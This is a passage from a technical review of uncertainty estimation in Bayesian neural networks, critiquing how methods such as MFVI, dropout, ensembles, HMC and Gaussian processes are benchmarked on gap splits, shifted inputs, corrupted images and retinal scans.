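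Researchers could test extrapolation with known outcomes by changing the gap splits to hold out the highest or lowest third of the rows instead of the middle third. This may also be more realistic, because new cases often lie beyond the old range, as when a builder starts selling larger houses. Neither Foong and colleagues nor Ober and Rasmussen tried it.

### Neural linear models

A neural linear model treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as fixed features and fits a Bayesian linear regression to them. With 50 hidden units, the regression has only 51 weights, so the exact posterior takes little computation. Because this posterior keeps all the correlations between the weights, the convexity result doesn't apply.

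Ober and Rasmussen tested several versions, which differ mainly in how they train the hidden layers. The simplest takes the hidden layers from a MAP network. The "regularised" version trains them to maximise the probability of the training outcomes averaged over the last layer's prior, with a penalty on large hidden-layer weights. The two "Bayesian noise" versions maximise a similar quantity but also average over an unknown noise variance. One fits its prior settings during training, and the other finds them by an automatic search on held-out training rows.

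The table shows average log-likelihoods for networks with two hidden layers.

| Model | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | −0.82 | −6.55 | 5.70 | −61.22 |
| Neural linear, MAP features | −0.71 | −5.89 | 6.65 | −41.73 |
| Neural linear, regularised | −0.69 | −95.79 | 8.58 | −12,294.53 |
| Neural linear, Bayesian noise, fitted priors | −0.61 | −4.22 | 8.61 | −5.84 |
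| Neural linear, Bayesian noise, searched priors | −0.54 | −3.87 | 7.96 | −2.29 |

The regularised model and the Bayesian noise model with fitted priors differ by 0.03 nats on the random naval splits, which is within the standard errors, but by more than 12,000 nats in the gaps. The regularised model's gap score has a standard error of about 7,500, so a few splits probably account for most of the difference. Even so, a researcher with only the random splits would have no reason to prefer either model.

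Both models have an exact posterior over the last layer, so correlated output weights are not enough to avoid the failure, and the hidden features also matter. If training produces features that all run straight across a gap, no combination of them can bend there, and the variance stays low, as it did for the straight line fitted to two clusters earlier. Ober and Rasmussen similarly point out that nothing in MAP training favors features that are useful for uncertainty outside the data.

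They also found that tuning greatly affects the scores. With "reasonable" default settings, a MAP network with one hidden layer scored −239 on the energy gaps and −271 on the naval gaps. After an automatic search over penalty strength, learning rates and training time, it scored −4.1 and −12.1. These scores are within the standard errors of the −6.5 and −15.7 that Foong and colleagues report for linearised Laplace. Foong and colleagues tuned their MAP networks too, but tried only 12 combinations of settings and two widths for the prior. Part of linearised Laplace's lead over MAP may therefore come from tuning. A fair comparison would give both methods the same search.

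Ober and Rasmussen nevertheless say that the MAP networks fail catastrophically on both datasets and that the Bayesian noise models don't. On energy, with one hidden layer, the average scores are −4.06 for MAP and −3.67 for the Bayesian noise model with fitted priors, and both standard errors are above 1. They base the distinction on scores for individual splits, which they don't report. The contrast is clearer on naval, especially with two hidden layers. But even on naval, their best neural linear model, which has one hidden layer, scores −1.17, about 4 nats below the constant prediction.

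### Rescaled and shifted inputs

Amirkhanian and Huber create unfamiliar inputs by multiplying the inputs in the test rows by 0.1 or 2, or by adding three standard deviations to them. This works on any dataset and moves many inputs outside the training range. However, they don't explain which outcomes they then compare the predictions with.

If the doubled inputs kept their original outcomes, the test can penalise a model for a correct prediction. The concrete dataset lists the kilograms of each ingredient in a cubic metre, which normally add up to about 2,350. Doubling them gives a cubic metre that weighs about 4,700 kilograms, twice as much as ordinary concrete. Nobody has measured the strength of such a mix, and there is no reason to expect it to match the original's.

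Keeping the original outcomes makes sense if the change represents a data-entry error. Someone who enters pounds as kilograms multiplies the amounts by 2.2, and a misplaced decimal point can multiply them by 0.1. The concrete has not changed, so neither has its strength, and the model should respond with a wide interval. But such an error would rarely change every feature by the same factor. In the concrete data, for instance, it would not change the age in days.

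The scoring causes a further problem. For each method, Amirkhanian and Huber calculate the average relative change in NLL over the three kinds of altered inputs:

Δ = (1/3) Σ_i |NLL_i − NLL_in| / |NLL_in|

where NLL_in is the score on the unaltered test rows. They do the same for RMSE. If the outcomes stay the same, a model that ignores its inputs has a Δ of zero, the best possible value.

Something close to this happened on the concrete dataset. The method that Amirkhanian and Huber propose had an RMSE of 16.8 on the unaltered rows, which changed by an average of only 15% on the altered ones. But the strengths in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 16.7, so always predicting the average strength would have been just as accurate. NUTS, trained on normalised data, had an RMSE of 5.0 on the unaltered rows and 98 on the doubled ones. NUTS looks much less reliable by this measure,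 but of the two methods, only NUTS had learned to predict the strength of ordinary concrete.

The measure also counts improvements as errors. Multiplying the concrete inputs by 0.1 lowered the method's NLL from 5.59 to 4.42, which registers as a 21% change. A more useful test would report coverage and interval width on the altered rows alone, and accuracy on the unaltered rows.

### Rows from another dataset

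Another approach is to give a model rows from a completely different dataset and check whether its predictive variance separates them from familiar rows. Hein and colleagues ran a similar test with images of house numbers, using the classifier's confidence instead of variance. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign row has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

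Foreign rows have no true outcomes, since a wine, for example, has no correct house price. The test can therefore measure detection, but not whether the intervals have the right width. If every familiar row has a predictive variance of 1.010 and every foreign row has 1.011, the AUROC is 1, but the 90% intervals are practically the same and the deferral rule would treat both kinds of row alike.

With tabular data, it is also unclear how to construct a foreign row. The wine data have 11 features and the Boston housing data 13, so the researcher has to decide which wine feature goes into which housing column and how to fill the remaining two. With raw values, many entries would be far outside their column's usual range, and a check of minimum and maximum values would catch them without a model. As the two-unit example shows, a network with independent weights can also widen its predictions that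 far from the training data and still be overconfident in a gap between training points. If the researcher first normalises each dataset separately, the foreign values fall within the familiar ranges, and only their combinations are unusual. This makes the test harder, but the result then depends on an arbitrary matching of columns.

The closest realistic case is a pipeline that sends a model the wrong file or puts the columns in the wrong order. The warehouse entered as a house is harder to detect. A model could have an AUROC of 1 on bottles of wine and still confidently predict a price for the warehouse.

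## Why a better posterior may not give better warnings

MFVI and MC dropout fail in gaps because of the approximation, since HMC gives wider predictions there for similar networks. But even the exact posterior can give predictions that are too narrow on unfamiliar inputs if the prior gives little probability to functions that differ on those inputs, and more accurate inference cannot correct this.

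### Certainty from exact inference

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a model that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Suppose they differ by 2 everywhere, g is right and the noise variance is 1. Each observation favours g by 2 nats on average, so five observations typically give odds of about 22,000 to 1 for g. The epistemic variance then falls to about 0.0002 at every input, however far it is from the data.

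This certainty is justified if one of the two functions is correct. The likelihood depends only on a function's values at the training inputs, so the spread of predictions elsewhere depends on which functions the prior allows. A neural network allows many more than two, but the ones that fit the data may still agree away from it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that papers on approximate inference often use OOD detection as a benchmark, which wrongly suggests that the true posterior must be good at it.

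They study infinitely wide networks to rule out approximation errors. If the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the width, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process as the width grows. The posterior for regression with Gaussian noise can then be computed exactly. The architecture determines the Gaussian process's kernel, which determines where the posterior is uncertain.

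### Kernels that track distance and kernels that don't

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2l²))

The length-scale l sets how quickly the outputs become unrelated. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the epistemic variance after training is

1 − Σ_i β_i(x) k(x, x_i)

where the coefficients β_i(x) depend on the training inputs and the noise. Far from all training points the sum is almost zero, so the variance returns to 1. The sum resembles a standard estimate of the density of the training inputs, which is why this model is uncertain where data are scarce.

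The kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs is different. For a single input feature, with all variance settings equal to 1, it is

k(x, x′) = 1 + (1/2π) √(a(x,x) a(x′,x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where a(x,x′) = 1 + xx′ and cos θ = a(x,x′)/√(a(x,x) a(x′,x′)). The prior variance is 1 + (1 + x²)/2, so it grows with distance from zero, wherever the data are.

The table compares the two kernels on the earlier example of ten training points at x = −1 and ten at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1 and l = 1.

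| Input | RBF: prior variance | RBF: after training | ReLU: prior variance | ReLU: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the clusters, x = −1 or 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.09 |
| In the gap, x = 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Far outside, x = 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 14 | 4.91 |

Both posteriors are exact. With the RBF kernel, the variance in the gap is more than four times its value at the clusters, while with the ReLU kernel it is only a third higher. If the true function bends sharply in the gap, the ReLU network will be overconfident there, and better inference cannot correct this.

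D'Angelo and Henning found a similar pattern with two input features. On data arranged in two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not uncertain in the centre or between the rings, where there were no data. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel. HMC on networks of moderate width gave uncertainties close to those of the infinitely wide networks, so the pattern isn't limited to them.

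The prior over the weights matters too. In one experiment, D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on the same network with two Gaussian priors, one whose variance shrank with the network's width and one whose variance did not. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but the spreads of their predictions away from the data were very different.

### When distance is the wrong guide

The RBF kernel works less well on images, where it measures distance pixel by pixel. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images per pair. RBF-like kernels were the most accurate but no better than other kernels at detecting foreign images. Some foreign images were closer to the training images than some test digits were. A short length-scale therefore made the model uncertain about familiar digits, and a long one made it confident about foreign images.

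A spread that grows with distance from the training data can also reduce accuracy. When the true function was periodic, a periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic kernel's spread stayed small far outside the training range, because it continued the pattern. D'Angelo and Henning see this as a trade-off between predicting well and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

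The trade-off is less severe for the deferral rule than it looks. If the function stays periodic outside the training range, the confident predictions are right, and referring those cases would waste money. But the pattern may stop there, and data from inside the range cannot be used to tell whether it does.

### HMC on a modern network

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied HMC to networks far larger than those in the UCI benchmark. One was a 20-layer network that classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers used 512 specialised processors and ran three chains, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over 40,960 training images. The total was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data.

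They also tested HMC on five UCI datasets with 20 random splits. It usually had the best RMSE and log-likelihood, although they took the scores for three of the five competing methods from an earlier paper.

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary test photographs but the least accurate on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes. The table gives accuracy and the total variation distance from HMC's predictions, which is 0 for identical class probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. In the row for HMC, the distance is between one chain and the other two.

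| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC, ordinary | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
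| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Stochastic gradient HMC with a cyclical step size came closest to full HMC, yet it was less accurate on corrupted images than Langevin dynamics, a cruder sampler. But distance from HMC doesn't predict robustness in general, since the single network was the farthest from HMC and did almost as badly as the cyclical sampler.

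A model's low accuracy on corrupted images would matter less if its confidence were also low. HMC, which approximates the posterior better than the ensemble, was slightly better at detecting images from other collections by low confidence. Its AUROC was 0.857 on photographs from a hundred other classes and 0.881 on house numbers, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. A specialised detector, which measures distance in the network's hidden layers, was somewhat better than HMC on the photographs (0.882) and much better on the house numbers (0.991).

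HMC may not have reached the exact posterior even with this much computation. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, they found that the chains agreed well on 91% of the predicted probabilities, but that some weights clearly differed in distribution between chains.

### A feature that is always zero

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor accuracy to directions in which the training inputs do not vary. The simplest case is a feature that is always zero in training, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image of a handwritten digit. The network multiplies this feature by a weight w. Since the product is always zero in training, w does not affect the likelihood. If w is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior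 equals its prior.

Suppose the prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature equals 2 at test time. In a linear model, the term 2w then has mean 0 and variance 4, so it adds 4 to the predictive variance and leaves the mean unchanged. The added variance is a good warning, because the data contain no information about the feature's effect.

In a deep network, the noise passes through nonlinear units and can change the mean as well. Consider a network with two hidden units,

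f(x) = max(0, x₁ + w₁x₂) + max(0, −x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₂ is always zero in training. For all training inputs, f(x) is the absolute value of x₁. Suppose that this is the true function and that x₂ is irrelevant. The weights w₁ and w₂ keep their priors, again with mean 0 and variance 1. If x₂ becomes 2, the mean prediction is 1.60 at x₁ = 0, where the truth is 0, and 1.79 at x₁ = 1, where the truth is 1. The noise has removed most of the difference between the two inputs.

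MAP training sets both weights to zero, where the prior density is highest, and the network predicts 0 and 1 correctly. Without the prior's penalty on large weights, both weights would stay at their random starting values.

The BNN's predictions are worse, but they come with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If x₂ did affect the outcome, the MAP network would be wrong without warning. The BNN may therefore still be the better choice for a system that can refer cases, but the MAP network is better if the system has to act on every input and most new features are irrelevant noise.

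The same happens whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation, as floor area and number of rooms did in the earlier house example. Because that model was linear, the exact posterior gave a correct warning for the large house with few rooms. In a deep network, the same uncertainty could also shift the predicted price.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to images of digits along chosen directions. The noise greatly reduced the BNN's accuracy but hardly affected the MAP network when it was added along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Rotating or shifting the digits, which mostly preserves the linear relations, did the BNN little harm. The larger network from the earlier study had an accuracy of 44% with HMC and 69%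 with MAP on heavily pixelated photographs.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks that are each close to a MAP solution. SWAG and MC dropout also stay close to ordinary training. MFVI may be protected because it understates the uncertainty, which reduces the noise in its predictions. This can improve accuracy even though it weakens the warning. The protection doesn't extend to a feature that is always zero in the training data, because MFVI's best distribution for the weight on that feature is the prior.

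Small training sets contain more such directions by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC's accuracy was 53.4% and MAP's was 66.4%, but with 1,000 both were about 90%. However, Raina and Schmah (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than corresponding non-Bayesian scores when networks had at most 5,000 training images. The findings are compatible because weights that the data don't constrain can both lower accuracy and make predictions more variable on unfamiliar images.

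### Priors based on the training inputs

To reduce the noise, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that depends on the training inputs. The weights from the input features to each first-layer unit get a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A feature that is always zero has zero variance, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the feature becomes 2, it adds 0.0004 to the variance instead of 4.

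This prior made BNNs more accurate on most corrupted images of digits and photographs, and often about as accurate as deep ensembles. Priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian did not solve the problem. The new prior did not help with spurious features, such as pixels that reveal the label in training but not at test time. Such pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the prior gives their weights a large variance.

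Using this prior also means assuming that unfamiliar directions don't matter. That is sensible for a corner pixel but could be dangerous for a feature such as flood damage, if it is absent from all past house sales. An added variance of 0.0004 would give practically no warning when the first flooded house appeared.

### Priors over functions

It is difficult to choose a prior over weights that gives wide predictions where they are needed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead specify a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. Training still adjusts a distribution over weights, but the penalty in the variational objective now compares functions:

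L(q) = E_q[log p(D|f)] − sup_X KL(q(f(X))‖p(f(X)))

Here f(X) denotes the network's outputs at a finite set of inputs X, and the supremum runs over all such sets. In practice, Sun and colleagues use randomly chosen sets.

Suppose one of the chosen inputs is a house of 900 square metres. The prior for its normalised price has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, while the network's distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence at this input is 1.81 nats, and it falls to zero if the network's standard deviation increases to 10. No sale constrains the price there, so training favours the wider prediction. Near the data, the likelihood counteracts this widening.

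However, the supremum can be infinite. A network with 751 weights produces 1,000 outputs at 1,000 inputs, but the possible outputs form a surface of at most 751 dimensions. An RBF Gaussian process spreads its probability over all 1,000 dimensions and gives that surface probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) proves that the objective isn't sensible for such combinations of priors and networks. Hron and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in the derivation of MC dropout. A small set of inputs can give a finite estimate even though the true value is infinite. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) modifies the divergence so that such priors can still be used.

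Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* by using a prior over functions that comes from the same network architecture. The divergence between functions then can't exceed the divergence between weights, which is finite. To compute the divergence between functions, they use a linear approximation of the network and, at each training step, take the largest value over several random sets of "context points". They report better accuracy, robustness to shift and detection of shifted inputs than a wide range of other methods.

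The results depend on which context points the user chooses. D'Angelo and Henning compare these methods to training on OOD examples, because both require the user to decide in advance which unfamiliar inputs matter. Context points with floor areas of up to 1,000 square metres should widen the prediction at 900 square metres, but they don't guarantee a suitable width at 9,000. Hein and colleagues' training on noise images had a similar limitation.

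### Distance-aware last layers

Another approach is to apply an RBF Gaussian process to the outputs h(x) of the last hidden layer. Distances between these outputs may reflect similarity better than distances between raw pixels do, and the Gaussian process's exact posterior is wide where h(x) is far from its values on the training data.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs stay far from the training data after passing through the hidden layers, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them there. With one training point, a noise variance of 0.1 and l = 1, an input at a hidden distance of 3 from that point has an epistemic variance of almost 1. If the network maps the same input to a hidden distance of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.10 and the warning disappears.

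A common remedy is to limit how much each layer can distort distances. In a residual network, a layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction never changes by more than half as much as the input does, each layer multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. After three such layers, the distance between two inputs is between an eighth of the original and about 3.4 times the original. These limits prevent different inputs from collapsing to the same point, but they also preserve distances in features that have no effect on the outcome. Two houses can then be far apart because of an irrelevant feature, and the system will refer cases it could have handled.

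The specialised detector in the HMC study detected house numbers much better than HMC's confidence did, which gives some support for using hidden distances. But the detector only ranked inputs by how unusual they were. A distance-aware last layer would also have to give intervals of the right width, which depends on whether l suits how the true function varies outside the data.

### Cold posteriors

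Researchers have also found that BNNs can predict better with a distribution that is deliberately narrower than the posterior. A tempered posterior is

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

where T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and T < 1 gives a "cold" one. If the posterior is Gaussian, this multiplies every variance by T. At T = 0.1, the exact epistemic variance in the house example falls from 2 to 0.2 for the large house with few rooms.

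*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that the ordinary posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than a single trained network, and that cooling it (T < 1) improved predictions considerably. If the prior and likelihood were right, T = 1 would give the best expected log-likelihood. A consistent benefit from cooling therefore suggests that the model is misspecified, unless inaccurate sampling explains the benefit.

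Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. In their tests with the earlier paper's sampler, cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. The altered copies provide extra information that the ordinary likelihood doesn't count properly. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own, so augmentation can't be the only cause. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

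Cooling also reduces the noise from unconstrained weights. At T = 0.01, the feature that becomes 2 adds a variance of 0.04 instead of 4. In experiments by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, cooling helped with some kinds of image noise but made results worse on brightened and striped digits, with no significant improvement on average. A researcher who chooses T by its score on familiar data may get better predictions there but much weaker warnings on unfamiliar inputs.

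### Shrinking disagreement in large models

An ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also shrink because its members are large. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) considers ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose the predictions of separate networks for an unfamiliar house have a variance of 2. If each member averages ten such networks, the variance between members is 0.2, and if each averages a thousand, it is 0.002. The variance approaches zero as the members grow, although the data still provide no information about the house and the individual networks disagree as much as before.

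The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. As the number of trees in each forest grew, the disagreement between forests fell across the whole input range. A user can recover the lost uncertainty by comparing the individual trees within a forest. A single large neural network may also behave like an average of many smaller ones, but it outputs only the average.

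Network size doesn't have this effect on every exact posterior. The infinitely wide ReLU network in the earlier example still had an epistemic variance of 4.91 at x = 5. But replacing an ensemble of small networks with an ensemble of large ones may narrow the predictions on an unfamiliar input without any new data to justify it.

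## Tests on images, medical scans and other large datasets

The 50-unit networks in the UCI benchmark have about a thousand weights, while many deployed systems have millions. It is hard to test whether UCI rankings carry over to larger networks, because the order of the methods changed with training time and between implementations. Studies of larger networks can still show whether any ranking holds across tasks, and several use test inputs that differ from the training data in known ways.

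### Corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers trained on ordinary data on increasingly altered versions of the test set. For photographs, the alterations were 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", so calibration can be checked on these images, unlike on images that belong to none of the classes the model learned.

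The tests used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Each ensemble had ten members, and the constant for temperature scaling was chosen on unaltered validation images. The table shows the quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
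|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| MFVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling does better than the ensemble at the lower quartile but clearly worse at the upper one. A researcher who compared the two only on nearly clean images would pick the method that does worse on badly corrupted ones.

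Temperature scaling, like recalibration in regression, corrects only the average confidence on familiar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues tested it on 37 million records of online advertisements, replacing some category labels with random ones, and found that it raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

An ensemble's members tend to disagree more on corrupted images, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the ensemble's benefit. Five members were enough for most of that benefit.

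ECE isn't a proper score, though, and on ImageNet dropout did worse than the single network on two scores that are. Its median Brier score was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the single network, and its median NLL was 3.05, compared with 2.91. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling, but on ImageNet only its calibration was better.

Handwritten digits are the closest the study comes to a small benchmark. MFVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin on strongly rotated or shifted ones. This lead did not carry over to photographs. On the advertising data, MFVI trained so badly that its NLL was 7.48, compared with a median of 0.55 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, the study reports results only for a version that treats just the last layer as uncertain. Even on CIFAR-10, MFVI needed a modified network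 with a distribution over only some of the layers, so "MFVI" refers to rather different methods across the datasets. The study includes no UCI regression data, so it provides only indirect evidence about UCI rankings, but it shows that a ranking from a small dataset can fail to hold on larger ones.

Even the best method, the ensemble, was unreliable in one test on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time. This figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the mixture contains, because each one counts as an error.

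### Referring retinal scans

Filos and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates by using them to make a decision. Their networks, with about 2.5 million weights, were trained to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They had 35,126 labelled training images, keeping a fifth for validation, and 53,576 test images. They trained nine networks per method from different random starts.

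For each method, they referred the most uncertain scans to an imagined specialist and measured accuracy on the rest. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probability of disease, averaged over the sampled networks before taking the entropy. A scan is therefore referred when that average is close to 50%, whether every network gives 50% or half give 1% and half give 99%.

Without referral, all methods had an accuracy of about 84% to 85%, which is modest because a model that called every test scan healthy would have scored 80.8%. With half the scans referred, accuracy was 92.4% for an ensemble of MC dropout networks, 91.3% for a single dropout network, 89.9% for a deep ensemble, 88.1% for MFVI and 86.1% for an ordinary network.

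The networks were then tested on scans from India, which came from a different population and were taken with different equipment. With half of these scans referred, the ensemble of dropout networks was again best, at 87.1%. The deep ensemble reached 84.3%, single dropout 84.1%, MFVI 81.1% and the ordinary network 77.5%. Compared with the original test scans, single dropout and MFVI each lost about seven points, and the two ensembles lost between five and six.

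Most of the loss for MFVI came from worse diagnoses rather than less useful uncertainty. Referral raised its accuracy by 3.8 points on the original scans and by 3.9 on the Indian ones. The gain for single dropout shrank from 6.8 points to 5.5.

### Did UCI methods "overfit" their uncertainty?

Filos and colleagues say that MFVI does better than dropout and ensembles on UCI but worse on the scans. They suggest that extensive tuning on UCI has led some methods to "overfit" their uncertainty to simple datasets.

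Their own table of UCI results doesn't fit this account. MFVI has the best log-likelihood on only one of the nine datasets, energy, and the worst on seven, so it does poorly on most of UCI, as it does on the scans. Deep ensembles are best on six datasets and dropout on two. The claim that MFVI leads on UCI rests on Bui and colleagues' average ranks. These put MFVI well ahead of dropout, but unequal training may have distorted them.

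Filos and colleagues did not directly test whether methods had been overfitted to UCI, since they took all the UCI scores from earlier papers and ran no UCI experiments. The UCI and scan benchmarks differ in network size, kind of output, score and who wrote the code, and any of these could change a ranking. Showing overfitting would require tuning a single implementation on UCI for different lengths of time and checking whether longer tuning made its uncertainty worse on the scans. A simpler explanation for MFVI's poor results in a large network is that it is harder to train there.

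Their practical complaint is better supported. HMC also ranked well on UCI, but running it on this dataset would take too much computation, and the UCI scores don't show this.

### The same scans with a larger network

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the study with more methods, over 400 combinations of settings and a 50-layer network about ten times as large as the earlier one. They chose the settings for their main results without using any shifted data.

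The table compares the two studies' results on the Indian scans. It shows the AUC (another name for the AUROC) as a percentage, which here measures how well the predicted probability of disease separates diseased scans from healthy ones. Referring scans at random would not change the AUC on average.

| Method | Filos and colleagues, no referral | Filos and colleagues, half referred | Band and colleagues, no referral | Band and colleagues, half referred | Band and colleagues, 70% referred |
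|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MAP) network | 73.8 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| MFVI | 74.5 | 77.8 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| MC dropout | 74.0 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.2 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout | 77.2 | 82.3 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 |
| Ensemble of MFVI | – | – | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

In the second study, MFVI and dropout rank in the opposite order after referral. Referring scans by dropout's uncertainty did worse than referring them at random, which would have kept the AUC near 94. On scans from the original source, dropout was still much better than MFVI, with AUCs of 95.3 and 85.5 after half the scans were referred. A hospital that compared the two methods only on familiar scans would therefore have chosen dropout, whose referrals failed on scans from abroad.

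The results look better by accuracy. With half the Indian scans referred, dropout's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.1% and MFVI's from 84.1% to 92.1%. Accuracy and AUC can diverge because confident misses lower the AUC more. Suppose 1,000 scans remain after referral, 990 healthy and ten diseased, and no specialist will see them. The model gives five of the diseased scans a 99% probability of disease and every other scan 1%. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its AUC is only 75%, because the other five diseased scans get the same probability as the healthy ones.

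The standard check would not have revealed the problem. On the Indian scans, before referral, most methods had a higher AUC than on familiar scans, and nearly all met the British health service's minimum for automated screening. Band and colleagues found that differences in the proportion of diseased patients did not explain this.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about MFVI. The second used a different network and different image processing, and it weakened the term in MFVI's objective that keeps the weights close to the prior. Farquhar, who worked on the first study, warns in his thesis that an approximation that does well in many settings may behave differently in one that looks very similar. The retinal scan studies are a good example, since even their datasets are the same.

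Band and colleagues also trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached perfect accuracy after referring about half of the scans, while the ordinary network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. Most other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. But every scan in this test set shows disease, so accuracy reflects only missed cases, and a model that labelled every scan as diseased would score 100% without referring any.

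### Shifts that arose in practice

Corruptions made by software may not resemble the changes in data that occur after a model is deployed. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. Three involve classifying images: animals photographed by camera traps at new locations, land use in satellite pictures from other years, and cells from new laboratory batches. For these, the researchers fine-tuned networks that others had trained on similar images.

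They removed the absolute value from ECE so that the score shows the direction of the error:

signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) (accuracy_b − confidence_b)

A negative value means overconfidence, which does far more harm than underconfidence under the deferral rule. This sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the choice of bins doesn't affect it. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 85% scores −0.15. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but Seligmann and colleagues found that most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

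On the three image tasks, an ensemble of any method was more accurate than a single model trained with that method. Ensembles of SWAG or MC dropout models were only slightly better than a plain deep ensemble. Single methods often ranked differently from their ensembles, and their ranking also changed between tasks. MFVI was about as accurate as an ordinary network on the animal and satellite images, but much worse on the cell images. A last-layer Laplace approximation was the best-calibrated single method on the animal images. On the other two tasks, it tended to be overconfident and was clearly less accurate than other methods.

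Ensembling mainly lowered confidence. That helps when the single models are overconfident, as they usually were, but it made ensembles underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. The ensemble of Laplace models on the animal photographs, for example, was the most underconfident of all.

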